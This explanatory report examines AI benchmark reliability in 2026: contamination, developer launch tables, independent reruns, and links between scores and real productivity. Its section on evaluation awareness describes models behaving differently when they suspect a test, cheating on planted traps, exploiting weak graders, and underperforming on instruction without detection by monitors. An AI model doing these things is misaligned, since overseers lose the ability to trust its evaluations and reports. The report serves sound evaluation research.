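The new set may well be harder than the old one, so the drop of 61 points may overstate how much Astra's perfect score owed to familiarity with old flaws. The new set has 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and OpenAI says that some of them may not allow the required kind of attack. If 10 of them don't, the highest possible score would be 50%, only 11 points above Astra's.

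The cap on turns also lowered Sol's score on the new set. With only 20 tasks, the simplest estimate of the standard error for Astra's 39.0% is about 11 points. Astra almost certainly does worse on the new set, but these results can't separate the effects of memory and difficulty.

Having human experts attempt both the old and new questions would help show whether the new ones are harder. On LiveBrowseComp, people found the two sets about equally hard, but models did much worse on the new one. This makes it much more likely that the old questions had become easier for models in particular.

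Even without a human comparison, the new set shows that Astra does more than repeat what it has read, because it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Astra also has a large lead over Sol on both sets, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models.

Fresh tasks soon become exposed, so someone has to write and check a new set every few months, and scores on each new set can't be compared with earlier ones. Removing exposed tasks, as Terminal-Bench did for version 4.0, takes less work but also requires rerunning every agent.

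### When a model recognises a test

Claude Opus 4.6 found the BrowseComp answers only after it suspected it was being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness, and recent system cards show it is becoming common.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work, with simulated tool replies. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's in 2.8%. In 0.76% of the original work, models' reasoning had also suggested they thought they were being tested, so they sometimes mistake real work for a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in its own scenarios Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest.

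Anthropic also looks for unspoken awareness of being tested. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable, because they come from different scenarios and methods.

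*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model's awareness of being tested matters most for tests of behaviour. A model that refrains from deleting files because it suspects a test may act differently in real use. For this reason, OpenAI says testers can treat an evaluation in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like a contaminated one. Apollo Research concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model showed high awareness of being tested.

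It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported only modest effects for Claude Sonnet 5. On OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown awareness. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour on these tasks. cheema complains that Anthropic gives the share of affected transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but not whether the model behaved better or worse in them, or by how much.

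*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its score and telling it a false purpose lowered it.

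One of peralice's experiments seems to contradict this. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". That line also hints at the test's purpose, so the two results may agree. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative.

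Scores for ability depend less on whether the agent can tell it is being tested, since a coding task calls for its best work either way. A model could still hold back, and OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, can do so without its monitors detecting it. Holding back would be a serious problem in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score makes a model look safer to release.

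A model that recognises obvious traps can also look more honest than it is. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's tests, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. So a low cheating rate on planted traps is a poor reason to skip reviewing a model's runs on an ordinary benchmark.

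## What is a self-reported score worth until someone else has run the test?

When a company releases a model, most of the scores in its launch table are self-reported, meaning that the company ran the tests itself. It chose the settings, the benchmarks and the competitors. Readers rarely get the records of the runs, so they can't check them for copied answers or faulty grading. Outside testers have rerun some of the benchmarks behind the big claims of 2026. When they repeated a test with similar settings, they usually got similar scores. Larger gaps appeared on benchmarks the company had not chosen.

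### GPT-6 Astra's launch table

In September 2026, OpenAI used a 40-row table to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, three Claude models and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rows cover subjects from coding to safety.

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Rows |
|---|---|
| Ahead of every other company's model | 21 |
| Tied for first | 1 |
| Behind at least one other company's model | 5 |
| No score for any other company's model | 13 |

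Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that include a competitor, which is a strong result, although OpenAI chose the rows. OpenAI also reported the five rows where Astra trails: Humanity's Last Exam, both sets of FrontierCode 1.1, and two composite indices from Artificial Analysis, one general and one for coding agents.

Three of those five rows are about coding, yet the announcement calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". It loses those three narrowly. On FrontierCode's Main set, for example, it scores 53.3% and Claude Fable 5 scores 53.5%. Most of its coding wins are narrow too, and the only coding row in which it leads every competitor by more than 2.1 points is an internal OpenAI test of database migration.

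According to the notes under the table, each score is the best result at any effort setting. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI used a harness with its own memory features. Astra scored 99.9% with this setup and 62.7% without it.

On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, reuse existing functions and follow the project's conventions. It ended with "The goal is clean, mergeable code." FrontierCode grades almost exactly these qualities. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the benchmark, and the model receives a similar instruction in Codex. But the note applies only to Astra's scores, and OpenAI gives no score without the instruction, so readers can't tell how much of Astra's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Main set came from the model.

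Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, has a score in only 17 of the 40 rows. OpenAI had little time to test it, because Anthropic released it on 1 September and Artificial Analysis published its results for Astra on 3 September. OpenAI left both Fable models out of three life-science rows because they refuse most of the questions.

A table can still hide a model's losses by leaving out its rivals' scores. The row for the Coding Agent Index has no score for Fable 5.1, though Artificial Analysis gave it 70 and Astra 67. The table also has no column for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which came out at about the same time and beat Astra on the general index.

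Nine rows report internal tests, and Astra has the best score in all nine. The scores may well be accurate, but nobody else can rerun the tests, inspect the grading or add a newer competitor. Companies also use internal tests to decide what to improve, so a model can become unusually good at them without training on any of the tasks.

Anthropic modified some of OSWorld 2.0's tasks and its grading for the Fable 5.1 system card, and OpenAI didn't use those results. OpenAI's figure of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 comes from a run by the benchmark's creators, who used the official settings and a subset of tasks that works without internet access. Astra's 72.6% is for the same subset, so the two figures are reasonably comparable.

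On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra scores 95.9% and Fable 5.1 scores 84.3%, but the scores for the Claude models reflect three changes to the test. The gap could be larger or smaller if all the models took the same version.

OpenAI labels the OSWorld figures as partial scores but doesn't say which measure it used for Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. In late October, no entry on Snorkel AI's list had full marks on more than 38.2% of tasks. The 59.3% is therefore probably an average that includes partial credit.

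Some of OpenAI's choices help its competitors. On ExploitGym, it used the scores of Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it ran the Claude models itself and let Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. However, it graded the answers with its own GPT-5.4, and model judges can be biased towards models from the same family.

### Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2

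By Franzen's count, one of Anthropic's two new models led 13 of the 15 rows in the company's November table. Gemini 4 Carbon won AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Fable 5.2 in AA-Briefcase's head-to-head ranking.

The count of 13 combines Fable 5.2, which any customer can use, with Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. Mythos has the leading results in cybersecurity and protein design, so most customers can't get those results. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that the developers did not use the same tasks on CyScenarioBench, one of the cybersecurity tests.

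Several lines have no score for Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had released it 12 days earlier, and only to selected cybersecurity defenders, so Anthropic may have had no way to test it. Carbon does have a score on FrontierCode 2.0, but it ran at a lower effort setting than Fable.

The AA-Briefcase ratings in Anthropic's table are within four points of those on Artificial Analysis's own leaderboard. Anthropic lists Opus 5.5 at 1,800 and Fable 5.2 at 1,785, and the leaderboard had them at 1,796 and 1,781 on 3 December. Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks private, so it presumably produced both sets of ratings. A launch table can therefore include independent results, but the developer still decides which ones to print.

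### No change overall, clear gains in coding

GPT-6 Astra only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, but the company reported significant gains for Astra in coding. Both can be true because the index is an average of tests, and Astra improved on some and got worse on others.

| Improved from Sol to Astra | Declined |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, by 6 points | GDPval-AA, by about 80 Elo points |
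| AA-Briefcase overall, by about 80 Elo points | Presentation on AA-Briefcase |
| Accuracy on factual questions, by 4 points | Customer support, scientific programming and long documents, by 2–3 points each |
| Hallucination rate, from 92% to 51% | |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model invents an answer when it should admit it doesn't know. Halving that rate is a large improvement, but an average across tests may not show it. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, a six-point gain on one test and a two-point loss on each of three others leave the average unchanged.

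Astra's improvement over Sol in coding is mostly in efficiency. It scored only two points higher on the Coding Agent Index, but at maximum effort it used about a third as many tokens. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so a coding task costs about the same with either model. On the general index, Astra used only about 10% fewer output tokens, and each task cost 75% more than with Sol.

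The independent run therefore supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is better at coding than Sol, but not its claim that Astra is the world's most intelligent model.

### Open-weight models that claimed to have caught up

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. In 2026, several Chinese developers released open-weight models with scores close to those of the best American ones.

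DeepSeek V4 Pro came first, in April. According to DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body, tested it on a wider set of benchmarks and concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it didn't select them based on DeepSeek's scores.

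Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June and placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again gives a lower overall estimate, close to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. But CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

CAISI's results for the two models and two of their competitors show where the claims held up.

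| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | public | 90% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 74% | 75% | 79% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | mostly private | 46% | – | 63% | – |
| PortBench | private | 44% | 42% | 60% | 61% |

On the science and mathematics questions, the open models matched or beat the Claude models. CAISI also reproduced the GPQA Diamond scores that both developers had reported, as well as the score Z.ai had reported on AIME 2026, a mathematics test.

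The open models fell behind on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI built itself. An agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Claude Opus 4.8, a gap of more than three standard errors.

Terminal-Bench shows a similar change between its older and newer versions. Z.ai's launch post, *GLM-5.2*, compares the model with Opus 4.8 on version 2.1. Its model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, gives a second comparison using each model's best reported harness. The Terminal-Bench maintainers ran both models on version 3.0.

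| Terminal-Bench | Who reported it | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1 | Z.ai, launch post | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Version 2.1, best reported harness | Z.ai, model card | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Version 3.0, both in Claude Code | Terminal-Bench | 5.1% | 21.1% |

Which model wins on version 2.1 depends on the harness. On version 3.0, the leaders scored about 34%. Opus 4.8 scored four times as high as GLM-5.2, whose 5.1% is about four of the 74 tasks.

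Every model scored much lower on version 3.0 because the tasks are harder, but GLM-5.2 also fell behind models it had appeared to beat on version 2.1. Terminal-Bench lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 75.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 74.6% on version 2.1, both below Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2. On version 3.0, both scored nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2. Possible explanations include training on public tasks or similar ones, weaker knowledge of new subjects such as chip design and music notation, and a poor fit between GLM-5.2 and Claude Code. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

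Z.ai's comparisons also left out the strongest competitors, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* explains that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable shortly after its launch and never released Mythos broadly. The comparisons do include SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming projects, on which GLM-5.2 scored 13.0%, half of Opus 4.8's 26.0%.

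Two months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) called it the latest Chinese open-weight model to claim parity with the Western frontier. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives Z.ai's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 as 28.3%, compared with the 5.1% the maintainers had measured for GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, both models share the same base, and every improvement came from further training. If the 28.3% holds up, two months of training were enough to largely fix GLM-5.2's weakness on the new tasks. The higher score could also mean that Z.ai trained the model for tasks very much like them.

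Z.ai also reports a 50% improvement on Z.ai Code Bench, its in-house test. Without the underlying scores, readers can't tell whether this was a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. FrontierSWE, an outside benchmark, provides better evidence. It ranked GLM-5.3 second, behind Claude Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This shows that GLM-5.3's progress in coding extends beyond Z.ai's own tests, though it doesn't establish parity in every area.

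### When the independent score is too low

An independent tester has no reason to inflate a model's score but may not know how to get its best performance. CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, harness and token budget. For example, CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Vals AI's leaderboard listed a model of the same name at 96.4% in September. DeepSeek may have updated the model in between, but the test conditions probably explain much of the gap.

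CAISI used a simple general-purpose agent and gave each SWE-bench task a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. It calculates weighted tokens as:

output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 600,000 different tokens, and the harness resends the growing history until the total input reaches 15 million. The weighted count is 200,000 for the output, 138,000 for the different tokens read and 300,000 for the total input, or 638,000 in all, so the agent would run out of its token budget before it finished. A customer would pay for the extra tokens.

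A shared budget is still useful for comparing models, as long as it doesn't limit some models more than others. PortBench allowed a larger budget, a million weighted tokens, yet Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same as Opus 4.6. The budget or the simple agent may have limited the newer model. If so, PortBench understates the gap between Opus 4.8 and the open models.

Small changes in settings also affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its output limit, and the benchmark's maintainers had not turned on a setting for longer outputs that might have helped.

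Even a single institute can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. CAISI's July assessment gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but a report published about two weeks later with the UK's AI Security Institute gives 24%. When an outside run scores lower than the developer's figure, testers therefore need to compare the settings before concluding that the developer exaggerated.

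### Who reruns the tests, and who pays

Benchmark makers know their own tasks best and often run the leaderboard. Testing each model can cost them thousands of dollars. Terminal-Bench's maintainers cover the cost with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute. The sponsors of version 3.0 included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Money from several rivals makes it harder to favour any one, and the maintainers let others inspect the trial data. But a company that gives no grant might wait longer for its model to appear. Some benchmark makers, such as Cognition, have a more direct interest because they compete on their own tests.

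Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test many models under common settings, often within days of a release. Epoch AI runs public benchmarks as well as its own. None of the three can test a model properly while its developer offers it only to selected customers. University projects usually have less money to spend, so they may run smaller tests. For example, Princeton's comparison of agents includes a cut-down version of SWE-bench Verified.

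METR sometimes gets access before a release, but on the developer's terms. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 without payment. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final version. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one strong result and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

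METR's observations date from 23 September, more than six weeks before the release. Its later report on Anthropic calls the tested snapshot "Model 3 Early", so the released version may behave somewhat differently.

Government institutes can get access that other testers lack. CAISI ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with some safeguards switched off, which keeps refusals from lowering their scores. But CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its parent agency, NIST, says the president has told CAISI to collaborate with leading American AI developers. A finding that Chinese models lag behind American ones suits the US government. The finding may still be right, and Terminal-Bench 3.0 also places GLM-5.2 behind American models, but the government's interest in the result is a good reason to want confirmation from elsewhere.

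A government body may also have trouble getting access to a foreign model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only some of the institutes' usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its overall rating depends on ExploitBench alone, so that rating is less certain than other models' ratings.

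### What outsiders can't check in a private test

PortBench's tasks have never been public, so DeepSeek and Z.ai could not have trained on them. CAISI also ran both companies' models on servers it controlled, and the tasks never reached the developers. It had less control over the tasks when it tested the American models, because it could only query them through cloud services.

PortBench's tests are hidden, so outsiders also can't check whether they reject good programs or accept bad ones. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath showed that faults in private tests can be serious. A high error rate in PortBench could make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

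Testers can reduce this problem without publishing everything. They could release a few sample tasks, let outside experts inspect the rest in confidence, and publish old tasks after replacing them. Comparing a private result with a recent public benchmark from another organisation also helps. GLM-5.2 did badly on both PortBench and Terminal-Bench 3.0, so faulty tasks in either one are less likely to explain the result.

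### What a claim must state

To repeat a score, another tester needs to know much more than the names of the model and benchmark. The table lists what a developer should state and what OpenAI stated in its announcement about GPT-6 Astra's score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| What to state | GPT-6 Astra's 57.9% |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, its safeguards, and any second model that takes over after a refusal | Model named; run in OpenAI's research environment or through its API |
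| Benchmark version and the tasks included | Version 4.0 |
| Harness and its version | Not stated |
| Added instructions, tools and internet access | No additions mentioned |
| Effort setting, and how many settings the developer tried | Best result at any setting; the setting itself is not stated |
| Trials per task, averaging rule and margin of error | Not stated |
| Limits on time, turns, tokens and memory | Not stated |
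| Grader, and whether partial work earns credit | Not stated, but the benchmark fixes both |
| Refused, failed or excluded trials, and how they count | Not stated |
| Who ran the test and who paid | OpenAI ran it |
| Source and settings of the competitors' scores | Not stated for this row |
| Results for each task and records of the runs | Not included |

The Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives several of these missing details for its own run of the same model. That run scored nearly the same, which supports OpenAI's figure, even though nobody could have repeated the test from the announcement alone.

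## Do high scores predict useful work?

An accurate score can still be a poor guide to what a company will gain from using the model. For the company to gain, work that passes the tests has to be good enough to use, it has to help people finish more, and the extra output has to be valuable to someone. Researchers studied each of these steps in 2026, mostly among programmers, and much of the gain was lost between one step and the next.

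### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In March 2026, METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

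The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as in their normal work, but did not know who had written them. They could accept a patch or request changes, and gave a reason for each rejection. METR told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so even good patches often fail a second review. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

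Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rates were 24 points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7). Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem.

A higher test score didn't always mean more mergeable work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the study's 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Most of the improvement was in patches that now worked but still had poor code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4 but wrote better code, and SWE-bench's tests don't measure code quality.

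METR also found that merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is much weaker. When METR included only models that led the field when they were released, the difference fell to about four points, with a standard error of 12.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write mergeable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the faults. It tested only one harness, and models have improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5. FrontierCode should have a smaller gap of this kind because a maintainer's requirements are part of its grade.

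### Does usable work add up to more output?

In early 2025, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But in a study that year, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI than without it. The developers had to explain the task, wait for the result, check it and correct it, and benchmark scores don't include this time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found large gains with newer tools. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

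The median pull request in the study by He and colleagues grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a public target can tempt people to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

It is harder to tell how much of the doubling came from AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, of about 14% and 18%, that could be due to chance. The researchers think these methods miss gains that grow with use.

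The study also offers a rare check on whether better models raise output at work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all came out during this period, and many people saw the two Opus models as large advances in coding. If those advances had raised output at work, the gap between developers who used AI and those who didn't should have widened. The study found no clear widening after any of the three releases. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after Opus 4.6, and the method can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at once.

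Some of the work moved to the reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and automated reviews became the norm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse. Quality could still have declined in ways that take longer to notice, for example if nobody on the team understands the new code.

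### Does more output create more value?

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI tools, from the first lines of code to the finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using AI privately.

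The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the developer produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A benchmark that grades patches measures work near the top of this table, while customers receive only what is in the last row. The researchers attribute the decline to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If code C and human effort H matter equally, the output of the next stage is:

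(0.5 × C^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. If AI then doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it could rise by only 26%. The equal weights are invented for this example, but with any weights, a low elasticity limits the gain from faster coding alone.

Unlike He and colleagues, Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on developers followed the timing of major model releases. Better models may therefore help programmers write more code, even if much of the benefit is lost before their software is released.

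They also looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, quickly in some stores and hardly at all in one. But the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps have almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them.

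Downloads and ratings leave out a lot of valuable software, especially programs that companies write for their own use. A program that saves an accounts department a day a week wouldn't appear in an app store. The figures are good evidence that more code doesn't automatically mean more use, but they can't show that the extra code was worthless.

### Comparing benchmark scores with work at AI companies

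AI developers can compare benchmark results with their own employees' work more directly than most companies can. OpenAI reported in November that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agents succeed in 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

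If those hours are the time a person would need, the agents' 50% time horizon on this work is about three hours. METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours on its own tasks with checkable answers. The two figures come from different tasks and perhaps different models, so the ninefold gap is only a rough guide. Naam reports even larger gaps at 80% success. The horizons he converted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

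Part of the gap probably exists because benchmark makers try to remove tasks that are unclear or impossible. At work, an employee may ask an agent to fix a problem that has no good fix, or forget to mention a requirement that everyone on the team knows. A failure on such a task counts against the agent, even if a person would have failed too.

OpenAI also said that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't increase as much as its researchers' output on individual tasks, because research has many other bottlenecks. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments.

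### Are checkable and open-ended tasks pulling apart?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on checkable tasks by rewarding correct answers, but nobody can write an equally reliable test for whether a research question is worth asking. If this view is right, scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks will increasingly overstate how well models do in jobs that depend on judgement.

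Their main evidence is an experiment all three ran with a larger team. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent received the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to computers for experiments. It then had to write its own paper, which the original paper's authors graded as if reviewing it for a conference.

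The researchers ran this test on two papers with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents drew conclusions from small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When an AI reviewer criticised a study's design, they usually added a caveat instead of changing it. Both also finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

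Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor harness is unlikely to explain them all. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answer to the same question, which may have made them less open to another approach.

The experiment supports the claim that a gap exists, but the researchers measured the gap only once, so the experiment can't show that it is growing. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

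In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. They are still weak at some of these tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, and he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

These findings are compatible, since models can improve at open-ended work but improve faster at checkable work. A strict standard can also hide progress. A paper whose score rises from 1 to 3 out of 6 is much better but may still be rejected, and a FrontierCode patch scores zero until it meets every blocker. To measure whether the gap between open-ended and checkable work is growing, testers would need to give successive models the same open-ended tasks and score them on a scale that registers partial improvement.

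Agents can do far more than short exercises, as large projects they completed in 2026 show. In July, the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the language Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, with one engineer driving most of the work.

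These rewrites are useful work, and no ordinary coding benchmark has tasks this large. But they contradict Kapoor and colleagues less than they seem to, because they are better evidence that agents can handle very long tasks than that agents can choose what to build. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so an agent can compare the two and correct its mistakes. And someone else decided years ago which features were worth having.

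A smaller project, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), tested whether an agent could deal with an outside organisation's requirements. The agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The researchers warn that app stores may soon receive many spam submissions, so an agent's ability to complete a real job doesn't guarantee that the result will be useful.

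### When benchmarks understate ability

Benchmarks can also make a model look less useful than it is. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness would badly understate what customers could get from it with OpenAI's memory features. Strict tests have a similar effect. OpenAI points out that the issues behind SWE-bench's tasks were written for people who could discuss them at length with the maintainers. An agent that fails a task when it has to guess might solve it if it could ask one question.

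Average scores can also hide an agent's ability to solve hard problems occasionally. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each independent attempt. It would score only 1% on a benchmark of such problems, but over 300 attempts it would have a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once. If a computer can check each answer quickly, as it can for many mathematical proofs, that 1% could be enough to settle a question that people have worked on for decades. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a problem that no answer key could have included when it contributed to the new result on gaps between primes.

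Early studies of AI at work can also be too pessimistic because they end before most of the gain appears. At the company that He and colleagues studied, most of the eventual gain came after the first month of use. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. A company with mostly old code might therefore get much less from the same model, whatever the model's benchmark score.
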